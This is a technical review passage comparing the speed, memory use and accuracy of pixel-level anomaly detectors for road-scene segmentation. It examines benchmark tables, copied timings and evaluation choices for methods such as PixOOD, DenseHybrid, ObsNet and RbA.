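*DenseHybrid* (Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić, 2022) reports the number of operations and the running time for its detector, which adds an outlier head to a segmentation network. Jung and colleagues report both for SML and its two filters. Both sets of measurements used an RTX 3090 and images of about two megapixels. The table shows the figures for each network alone, then what each step adds.

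| Network or added step | Operations (billions) | Milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ with ResNet-101 (Jung and colleagues) | 2,139.86 | 60.54 |
| SML | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Boundary suppression | 0.15 | 13.25 |
| Smoothing | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| LDN-121 (Grcić and colleagues) | 202.3 | 60.9 |
| DenseHybrid | 0.1 | 2.8 |

LDN-121 and ResNet-101 take the same time, although ResNet-101 needs over ten times as many operations. LDN-121 is a DenseNet, a design in which each layer uses the outputs of many earlier layers, so it moves a lot of data for each multiplication, which can make it slow for its operation count. But the ResNet-101 time is also suspiciously short. It implies 35.3 trillion operations per second, or 99% of the card's single-precision peak, which real networks rarely approach. Half precision or a faster convolution algorithm may explain it.

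Operation counts predict running time even less reliably for the added steps. Boundary suppression and smoothing need similar numbers of operations, but suppression takes 37 times as long. It has four rounds that must run one after another, while smoothing is a single convolution. If DenseHybrid's extra operations ran at the speed of the LDN-121 network, they would take 0.03 milliseconds instead of 2.8.

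A program that exponentiates the logits, adds them up and takes the logarithm spends most of its time moving data. The logits of a 2048 by 1024 image take up 159 MB, and an RTX 3090 needs about 0.17 milliseconds to read them once. If the program runs these as separate steps, it reads and writes large arrays several times. Combining the steps into one would save most of that time without changing the number of operations.

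In absolute terms, DenseHybrid still adds little running time. It increases the time per image by 4.6%, to 63.7 milliseconds, or 15.7 frames per second. The segmentation network alone is too slow to reach the 25 frames per second that de Martino and colleagues aim for, so a faster detector wouldn't be enough to meet that target.

SynthCP redraws the scene and runs the segmentation network twice, and its operation count and running time agree well. Jung and colleagues list 4,551 billion operations and 146.9 milliseconds for it. The two passes through their segmentation network account for 4,280 billion of those operations and 121 of those milliseconds, and the generator accounts for the rest. SynthCP therefore takes 2.4 times as long as one pass through the segmentation network.

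### Numbers that travel between papers

Several timings are probably not independent measurements. Grcić and colleagues list SynthCP with the same time and operation count that Jung and colleagues published a year earlier. They also list its speed as less than one frame per second, but the time in the same row, 146.9 milliseconds per image, equals 6.8 frames per second.

The row for SML on LDN-121 lists 75.4 milliseconds and 202.6 billion operations. Jung and colleagues measured an overhead of 14.48 milliseconds and 0.26 billion operations for SML with both filters on their own network. Adding that overhead to the figures for LDN-121 alone gives the printed values after rounding. The row is therefore probably a sum, and the comparison that makes DenseHybrid's overhead look five times smaller than SML's depends on a measurement from another group's code.

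*DenseHybrid* and the later paper by Gummadi and colleagues both list SynBoost at 1,055.5 milliseconds. Two separate measurements are unlikely to agree to a tenth of a millisecond, so the later paper seems to have taken the figure from the earlier one. SynBoost's time and the 24.5 milliseconds listed for a bare segmentation network would then come from different experiments, which would also explain why they are so far apart.

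SynBoost is slow by any measurement, but finding the same figure in two papers does not confirm it, because copying a published number is normal practice.

### PixOOD before and after optimization

de Martino and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of how much the implementation matters, because they timed one detector in several versions. The original PixOOD program runs its networks on the graphics processor, then copies the results to the CPU for scoring and copies the scores back. The CPU works in 64-bit precision and handles one class at a time.

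They moved the scoring to the graphics processor, where calculations with 32-bit numbers are much faster. Some of the probabilities are too small for a 32-bit number to represent, so they computed logarithms instead. They then switched to precomputed scores and compiled the whole program with TensorRT, NVIDIA's tool for speeding up trained networks. The table shows milliseconds per image for images 640 pixels wide.

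| Version | RTX 4060 (desktop) | Jetson AGX Orin (embedded) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, scoring on the CPU | 106.0 | 234.7 |
| Scoring on the graphics processor | 22.8 | 62.1 |
| Compiled, single precision | 11.9 | 25.6 |
| Compiled, half precision | 5.5 | 13.3 |

Moving the scoring cut the time by about three quarters on both machines and changed AP by less than 0.15%. Compilation and half precision brought the total speed-up to about 20 times on the desktop card and 18 times on the embedded computer. Every version used one forward pass.

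A factor of 18 is larger than most of the differences between detectors in the other papers, so a ranking by speed can reverse if one group optimizes its code and another doesn't. The size of this factor also suggests that the 72.54 seconds for the Mahalanobis distance shouldn't count against the method, since PixOOD also uses a Mahalanobis distance, though only in two dimensions.

The energy measurements show that the original program underused the graphics processor. On the embedded computer, it used 1.80 joules per image over 240 milliseconds, an average of 7.5 watts. The compiled version averaged 33 watts but finished so quickly that it used only 0.44 joules. The real saving is greater, because the 1.80 joules excludes the energy the CPU used for scoring. On the desktop card, the compiled version used 0.56 joules. The two machines' efficiency can't be compared from these figures, because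 the desktop sensor covers the entire card, including its memory, while the embedded sensor covers only the chip's graphics supply.

PixOOD's best accuracy and best speed were measured at different image sizes. It reached an AP of 87.46% on the road area of LostAndFound with images of 2048 by 1024 pixels, a size for which de Martino and colleagues give no running time. The running time of 13.3 milliseconds is for images 640 pixels wide. On de Martino and colleagues' railway images, AP was 39.51% at that width and 46.77% at 896 pixels, where the embedded computer needed 28.2 milliseconds.

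A full-size LostAndFound image has about four times as many patches as a railway image 896 pixels wide. If running time grew in proportion, PixOOD would take roughly 114 milliseconds per image on the embedded computer, or 9 frames per second. It would probably take longer, because attention layers compare every patch with every other patch. So the results show real-time detection on a computer small enough for a car, but not at the accuracy that ranks PixOOD first.

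de Martino and colleagues, who know of no earlier systematic study of this kind, cover a single method and plan to extend the work to others. How the other families would do after the same treatment is still open.

### Estimating memory

None of the timing tables in these papers includes peak memory. Besnier and colleagues rate memory with ticks and dashes but give no figures in bytes. All the timed desktop runs of PixOOD fitted on a card with 8 GB, so their peak memory on the card was at most 8 GB.

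The next table fills part of the gap with calculated estimates of what each detector adds to a DeepLabv3+ network with ResNet-101 for one 2048 by 1024 image in single precision. The network has about 60 million weights. Weights and statistics occupy memory all the time, while temporary arrays occupy it only during processing.

| Method | Extra weights and statistics | Extra temporary arrays |
|---|---|---|
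| MSP, entropy, maximum logit, energy | none | up to 159 MB |
| Dropout, one pass at a time | none | 168 to 319 MB |
| Ensemble of three, one after another | 480 MB | 159 MB |
| ObsNet | 240 MB | about 600 MB |
| Mahalanobis, one covariance matrix per class | 20 MB | 67 MB to 1.3 GB |
| ODIN | none | about 7 GB |

ODIN needs by far the most memory because the network's intermediate outputs must be kept for its backward pass. The outputs of the 100 convolutions in the ResNet-101 backbone's main path contain 1.74 billion numbers, or 7 GB, while the largest single output takes up only 268 MB. A program can reduce the 7 GB by storing outputs more compactly or by recomputing some of them, but recomputing takes more time. ODIN's tick for memory in the 2021 table is reasonable only if one counts weights alone.

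The estimate for ObsNet is less certain. It assumes that ObsNet takes features from the end of all four backbone stages and that the program keeps them in memory until the segmentation network finishes. In that case ObsNet needs slightly more extra memory than the ensemble, even though the 2021 table gives ObsNet a tick and the ensemble a dash. Running the two networks side by side, layer by layer, would avoid most of the 600 MB. The estimate for weights matches the overhead Besnier and colleagues acknowledge, one extra segmentation network.

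Speed and memory also depend on each other. A program can run 50 dropout samples as one batch, which uses the graphics processor better, but it must then hold 50 sets of layer outputs in memory at once. The Mahalanobis detector can compare a position with all 19 classes in one step using 1.3 GB, or go through the classes one by one using 67 MB. The same trade-off applies to PixOOD, where computing the distances from every patch to every prototype together would take 810 MB at full image size. If a reported latency comes from the fast version and the memory figure from the low-memory one, no single version achieves both.

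### How to measure fairly

These problems suggest a procedure for comparing detectors on one machine:

1. Use the same segmentation network, image size and numerical precision for every detector. Half precision alone made PixOOD about twice as fast.
2. Process one image at a time. A batch of eight images in 80 milliseconds amounts to 100 frames per second, but a car would have to wait 80 milliseconds for each result, plus the time it takes to collect the images.
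3. Run the program a few dozen times before timing it, because the first runs include one-off work such as reserving memory.
4. Make the program wait for the graphics processor before starting the timer and again before stopping it. de Martino and colleagues used timing markers that the graphics processor itself records, and averaged 2,000 runs.
5. Stop the timer only when the finished anomaly map is available at full resolution, with all scoring and filtering included.
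6. Time the segmentation network alone as well, so that readers can see both the total and what the detector adds.
7. Record peak memory during the same runs, for the same version of the program.
8. Measure accuracy with that version too, at the same image size.

The last step catches programs that run fast but produce wrong output, which a timing test alone would miss. When de Martino and colleagues first compiled PixOOD's backbone in half precision for the embedded computer, the output of its attention layers was almost unrelated to the correct values. To fix this, they had to replace NVIDIA's combined attention routine with separate operations.

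PyTorch, the software behind many of these detectors, can undercount peak memory because it tracks the graphics memory it assigns to arrays but not the memory that TensorRT reserves for itself. On the Jetson, the CPU and the graphics processor share the same 64 GB, so a useful measurement there has to cover the whole program.

Even the timings of de Martino and colleagues exclude loading the image and normalizing its colours, which a car has to do for every frame. They are also only averages. An average is enough for PixOOD, which does the same work on every image, but not for a detector like Yan and Elger's, which checks each suspicious region separately. If the limit is 40 milliseconds per frame, a detector that takes 20 milliseconds on an empty road and 60 on a crowded one could have an acceptable average but would exceed the limit whenever the road was crowded.

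## Accuracy compared across the families

Published accuracy figures, like published timings, are hard to compare because most groups test a new detector on their own network and copy the other figures from earlier papers. The 2021 table is better controlled than most comparisons because one team ran eleven methods on one segmentation network. But its figures are hard to reconcile with later benchmarks, partly because researchers disagree about which pixels a detector should find.

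### Eleven methods on one network

Besnier and colleagues trained a separate SegNet segmentation network for each of CamVid-OOD, StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly. The table gives AUROCs in percent. The void class is an extra output for background and unlabelled regions, and its probability is the anomaly score.

| Method | CamVid-OOD | StreetHazards | BDD-Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 59.3 | 67.3 | 53.1 |
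| Void class | 80.2 | 73.5 | 75.3 |
| Softmax (MSP) | 83.2 | 80.8 | 80.1 |
| Temperature scaling | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.9 |
| Test-time augmentation | 82.1 | 82.7 | 82.0 |
| ODIN | 85.3 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| ConfidNet | 85.1 | 90.3 | 81.9 |
| Noisy weights | 86.4 | 90.7 | 82.5 |
| Ensemble of three | 87.7 | 88.9 | 82.3 |
| Dropout, 50 passes | 90.1 | 92.2 | 82.6 |
| ObsNet | 90.9 | 92.7 | 82.8 |

ObsNet leads on all three datasets, with dropout less than a point behind. Most methods score so closely on BDD-Anomaly that their order may be partly due to chance, and Besnier and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs.

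The detectors' ranking also depends on the segmentation network. On BDD-Anomaly with SegNet, test-time augmentation is 1.9 points better than the MSP. With DeepLabv3+ it is 2.6 points worse, and ObsNet's lead over the MSP shrinks from 2.7 points to 1.6.

These AUROCs cover ordinary mistakes as well as unknown objects. Besnier and colleagues also tested most of the methods on the original CamVid images, without the pasted animals. The change in AUROC between the two versions roughly indicates how well each method handles the animals.

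| Method | CamVid, no animals | CamVid-OOD | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Void class | 67.3 | 80.2 | +12.9 |
| Dropout | 88.5 | 90.1 | +1.6 |
| Noisy weights | 85.6 | 86.4 | +0.8 |
| ObsNet | 90.3 | 90.9 | +0.6 |
| Ensemble | 88.1 | 87.7 | −0.4 |
| MSP | 84.4 | 83.2 | −1.2 |
| ODIN | 87.9 | 85.3 | −2.6 |
| ConfidNet | 88.6 | 85.1 | −3.5 |

Without the animals, ConfidNet is slightly better than both the ensemble and dropout. Adding one animal per image cuts its lead over the MSP from 4.2 points to 1.9, so it seems to be better at finding ordinary mistakes than unknown objects. ODIN shows the same pattern to a lesser degree. These results support the dashes for ConfidNet and ODIN in the 2021 table better than the CamVid-OOD scores alone do. The void class shows the opposite pattern, probably because it learned to mark things outside the class list rather than the network's mistakes.

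A method can also give realistic probabilities without being good at ranking pixels. Temperature scaling had the lowest calibration error on all three datasets, meaning its confidence was closest to the network's actual accuracy, but its AUROC was never more than two points above that of the MSP.

### Which pixels count as positives

Average precision depends heavily on which class is treated as positive. If 1% of pixels are OOD, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the others, its precision at that threshold is about 16% with OOD as the positive class and about 99.9% with in-distribution as the positive class.

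| | OOD pixels as positives | In-distribution pixels as positives |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels the detector assigns to the positive class correctly | 9,500 | 940,500 |
| Pixels it assigns there wrongly | 49,500 | 500 |
| Precision | 16% | 99.9% |
| AP of a detector that guesses | 1% | 99% |

Both columns describe the same detector at the same threshold. The AUROC would be the same for both, because it does not change when the classes and the direction of the score are both reversed.

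This explains much of the gap between two published results for ObsNet on StreetHazards. Besnier and colleagues report an AP of 98.9%. In their paper on Robusta, Hariat and colleagues report 10.91% for ObsNet trained with the same kind of local attacks.

Besnier and colleagues don't state which pixels are the positives. They define AUROC as if the positives were confident pixels, but describe FPR95 in terms of detected errors. For AP, the positives must be the correctly labelled pixels. A detector that guesses has an AP equal to the share of positives, and SegNet labels 87.0% of the pixels in BDD-Anomaly correctly. The autoencoder's AUROC on that dataset is 53.1%, barely better than guessing, and its AP is 88.0%.

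Hariat and colleagues adopt the evaluation of Hendrycks and colleagues, with OOD pixels as the positives. Their figures fit this choice, since some APs are below 2% even where the AUROC is close to 90%. They also used DeepLabv3+ with a ResNet-50 backbone in place of SegNet, and they tested for unknown objects only, without counting ordinary mistakes. The re-test isn't fully independent, because Andrei Bursuc is an author of both papers. Its results are in percent:

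| Method | StreetHazards, AUROC | StreetHazards, AP | StreetHazards, FPR95 | BDD-Anomaly, AUROC | BDD-Anomaly, AP | BDD-Anomaly, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.60 | 6.91 | 35.74 | 85.15 | 4.50 | 28.78 |
| Deep ensemble | 87.94 | 8.32 | 30.29 | 84.80 | 5.24 | 28.55 |
| ObsNet, no attacks | 94.96 | 10.58 | 16.74 | 87.66 | 1.01 | 19.50 |
| ObsNet with attacks | 95.37 | 10.91 | 15.78 | 88.16 | 1.71 | 21.71 |

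ObsNet is clearly better than the MSP on StreetHazards by all three measures, even though its AP of 10.91% is far below 98.9%. The local attacks help little on this network, raising AP by less than a point on both datasets and making FPR95 slightly worse on BDD-Anomaly.

On BDD-Anomaly, ObsNet has a better AUROC and FPR95 than the MSP but a much lower AP. This can happen when a detector gives its highest scores to normal pixels. Suppose an image has 100,000 pixels, 100 of them OOD, and a detector ranks 1,000 normal pixels on class edges first, the OOD pixels next and everything else last. Its AUROC is about 99%, because each OOD pixel outranks 99% of the normal ones, but its AP is about 5%, because the first 1,000 pixels it flags are all false alarms. ObsNet learns from segmentation errors, many of which lie on edges, so it may also be giving its highest scores to normal edge pixels.

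The re-test also weakens the case for ensembles. The deep ensemble improves AP by 1.4 points on StreetHazards and 0.7 on BDD-Anomaly, where its AUROC is slightly lower than the MSP's. Hariat and colleagues also tested four related methods that use fewer resources (TRADI, MIMO, BatchEnsemble and LP-BNN), and none improved AUROC by more than 1.8 points on StreetHazards or 0.2 on BDD-Anomaly.

### Rankings from whole images

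Many of these detectors first succeeded on whole images. Angus and colleagues found that the detectors that do best on whole images are often not the best at scoring individual pixels.

One of their test sets comes from SUN, which covers 908 kinds of scene, from streets to conference rooms. They treated SUN labels that also exist in Cityscapes as known, left out ambiguous ones such as "wall", and counted the rest as OOD. The other is the Indian driving dataset, where they compared only auto-rickshaws with cars. After they mixed in Cityscapes images, OOD pixels made up about a quarter of the first test and an eighth of the second, far more than in a typical road-obstacle test.

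With PSPNet on SUN, the Mahalanobis distance did best, followed by ODIN and then the MSP, as in whole-image tests. On the Indian road images, ODIN did best, followed by the MSP and then the Mahalanobis distance. The difference may be because many SUN images show entirely unfamiliar scenes, which makes testing on them more like a whole-image test.

Rankings can also change with the network, as they did for the confidence branch and mutual information. Angus and colleagues consider the DeepLabv3+ results less conclusive than those with PSPNet because the ranking also varied by metric. One metric was their own MaxIoU, the highest value of $TP/(TP+FP+FN)$ at any threshold.

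Some of the differences may come from the metric calculation, which used 400 evenly spaced thresholds between 0 and 1 to save computation. Pixels with an MSP above about 0.9975 then count as tied, and a confident network can produce many such pixels. This may have given an advantage to methods whose scores are more spread out.

### Benchmarks with unknown objects as positives

Road benchmarks always treat unknown objects as the positive class, which avoids the problem of choosing one. Rai and colleagues compare their Mask2Anomaly with methods from most of the other families on the public validation images of SegmentMeIfYouCan. Values are in percent.

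| Method | Family | RoadAnomaly21, AP | RoadAnomaly21, FPR95 | RoadObstacle21, AP | RoadObstacle21, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | softmax | 40.4 | 60.2 | 43.4 | 3.8 |
| ODIN | perturbation | 46.3 | 61.5 | 46.6 | 4.0 |
| Dropout | perturbation | 29.2 | 77.9 | 7.9 | 43.8 |
| Ensemble | several networks | 16.0 | 80.0 | 4.7 | 98.3 |
| Mahalanobis | feature distance | 22.5 | 86.4 | 25.9 | 26.1 |
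| Lis and colleagues | reconstruction | 76.4 | 20.5 | 70.3 | 1.3 |
| SynBoost | reconstruction, outliers | 68.8 | 30.9 | 81.4 | 2.8 |
| Void classifier | outliers | 39.3 | 66.1 | 9.8 | 43.6 |
| Entropy maximization | outliers | 80.7 | 17.4 | 94.4 | 0.4 |
| Mask2Anomaly | regions, outliers | 94.5 | 3.3 | 88.6 | 0.3 |

Dropout and the ensemble do much worse than the MSP here, unlike in Besnier and colleagues' tests. The two comparisons use different networks, different definitions of a positive and perhaps different scoring formulas, which may explain the disagreement. On RoadObstacle21, the ensemble's FPR95 is 98.3%, worse than the 95% expected from random guessing.

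The figures in comparison tables often come from different networks. Rai and colleagues list an AP of 14.59% for the maximum logit and 25.79% for the energy score on the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images. These two scores are almost identical on a confident network, so the 11-point gap suggests that the results come from separate experiments.

Mask2Anomaly's results depend heavily on how the program combines its outputs. With the same trained network, applying a softmax to the class scores and a sigmoid to the masks gave an AP of 95.5% on RoadAnomaly21, while applying a sigmoid to both gave 25.0%. The comparison tables seem to mix two formulas, since the SegmentMeIfYouCan figures match a version with an extra final softmax and the Fishyscapes figures match the version without it. Leaving out that softmax would raise AP on RoadObstacle21 from 88.6% to 92.9%, still below the 94.4%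 for entropy maximization.

Results on the hidden test images are more reliable because nobody outside the benchmark can use the labels for those images to tune a method. The next table gives the standings that Nayal and colleagues published with RbA, so it leaves out later methods such as PixOOD. All values are percentages, and F1 is the component score. NFlowJS trains on artificial outliers from a generative model, and PEBAL trains the network to abstain on outlier pixels.

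| Method | Real outlier data | RoadAnomaly21, AP | FPR95 | F1 | RoadObstacle21, AP | FPR95 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lis and colleagues | no | 52.3 | 25.9 | 12.5 | 37.7 | 4.7 | 8.4 |
| ObsNet | no | 75.4 | 26.7 | 45.1 | not listed | | |
| NFlowJS | no | 56.9 | 34.7 | 14.9 | 85.6 | 0.4 | 50.4 |
| RbA | no | 86.1 | 15.9 | 42.0 | 87.8 | 3.3 | 50.4 |
| SynBoost | yes | 56.4 | 61.9 | 10.0 | 71.3 | 3.2 | 37.6 |
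| PEBAL | yes | 49.1 | 40.8 | 14.5 | 5.0 | 12.7 | 5.5 |
| DenseHybrid | yes | 78.0 | 9.8 | 31.1 | 87.1 | 0.2 | 50.7 |
| Entropy maximization | yes | 85.5 | 15.0 | 28.7 | 85.1 | 0.8 | 48.5 |
| RbA | yes | 90.9 | 11.6 | 46.8 | 91.8 | 0.5 | 60.9 |

The method of Lis and colleagues scores lower on the hidden test images than on the validation images, by 24 points of AP on RoadAnomaly21 and 33 on RoadObstacle21. On RoadAnomaly21, it clearly beats SynBoost on the validation images but trails it on the hidden ones. A validation lead of a few points is therefore weak evidence that one method is more accurate than another.

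ObsNet does surprisingly well for a detector that trains on faint noise. It has the highest F1 of any method without real outlier data. Hariat and colleagues list an AP of 75.4% for ObsNet, 28.0% for the MSP and 17.7% for a deep ensemble. The network they trained to mark Robusta's inserted outliers had a lower AP than ObsNet (70.3%) and a worse FPR95 (45.3% against 26.7%), but a slightly better F1 (48.2% against 45.1%).

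A detector can have a high AP and still outline objects poorly. On RoadAnomaly21, entropy maximization nearly matches RbA without outliers in AP, but its F1 is 13 points lower. A detector can also do well on one benchmark and poorly on another. PEBAL reaches 59.8% AP on the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images in Rai and colleagues' table, but only 5.0% on RoadObstacle21.

### The same network for every score

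RbA runs on Mask2Former with a large transformer backbone, while most of the methods ranked against it used convolutional networks. To separate the effect of the method from that of the network, Nayal and colleagues trained PEBAL and DenseHybrid on the same Mask2Former. PEBAL's AP on Road Anomaly rose from 44.4% to 79.0%, and DenseHybrid reached 78.6%. The maximum logit reached 77.3% without any outlier training. RbA with outliers was still ahead at 85.4%, but its lead over PEBAL shrank from 41 points to 6.

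On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, the stronger network helped less. PEBAL's AP was 62.7%, slightly below the 64.4% it had on its original network. DenseHybrid's was 36.9%, far below the plain maximum logit's 58.5%. Rai and colleagues list DenseHybrid at 63.8% in one of their tables, so its published APs on this test set span 27 points.

The backbone affects accuracy even more than RbA's results with ResNet-101 suggested. Without outlier training, RbA's AP on Road Anomaly is 78.5% with Swin-B, 65.7% with the Mix Transformer, and 21.6% with WideResNet38, another convolutional network. When a comparison uses a different backbone for each family, the differences in accuracy can easily come from the backbones rather than the detectors.

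More recent results suggest that several families can reach similar accuracy. HyperAI's *Anomaly Detection On Road Anomaly*, which collects published results, lists APs of 90.3% for RbA, 89.1% for the diffusion-based DOoD, and 85.6% for cDNP, which measures distances to the nearest training features. It lists SynBoost at 41.8% and SML at 25.8%. These figures need some caution because the RbA figure is almost five points higher than the best result that Nayal and colleagues give for this test set.

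### When only the road counts

PixOOD's top position on LostAndFound depends on scoring only the road. De Martino and colleagues describe this as standard practice for LostAndFound, Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan. RoadAnomaly21 is an exception, because its anomalies can appear anywhere in the image (Chan, Lis and colleagues, *Segment Me If You Can*, the benchmark's page). Results on that set are therefore better evidence of how a detector handles a whole scene.

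PixOOD's AP on LostAndFound falls from 87.46% when only the road is evaluated to 0.20% on the full frame. At the threshold that detects 95% of obstacle pixels, the share of normal pixels it flags rises from 1.81% to 70.49%. Both tests contain the same obstacles, so this threshold should be the same in both.

If the road fills about 15% of each image, as in LostAndFound-NoKnown, these rates mean roughly 5,800 false-positive pixels on the road and 1.5 million in the whole image. PixOOD would then flag about 83% of the pixels outside the road. De Martino and colleagues attribute the collapse entirely to false positives there.

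Unlabelled objects beside the road are unlikely to explain a rate of 83%, since buildings, trees and sky fill most of that area and all three are Cityscapes classes. Either the network represents these surroundings very differently from those it trained on, or something is wrong with the labels or the test. The newer DINOv3 backbone does no better in practice, with a full-frame AP of 0.31% and an FPR95 of 62.11%.

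PixOOD's results on railway images show that a full-frame test need not end this badly. De Martino and colleagues trained PixOOD on ordinary railway scenes and tested it on OSDaR-AR, a set of 1,800 frames with obstacles added by augmented reality. They scored every pixel at three image widths, with these results in percent:

| Image width | DINOv2, AP | DINOv2, FPR95 | DINOv3, AP | DINOv3, FPR95 |
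|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,792 pixels | 43.62 | 30.07 | 56.75 | 29.77 |
| 896 pixels | 46.77 | 31.63 | 24.88 | 45.63 |
| 640 pixels | 39.51 | 37.43 | 10.60 | 56.42 |

DINOv3 is 13 points better at the largest size and 29 points worse at the smallest, where its larger patches leave too little detail to find small obstacles. The added obstacles may be easier to detect than real ones if adding them leaves traces in the image. Even so, the best version flags almost 30% of normal pixels when set to catch 95% of obstacle pixels.
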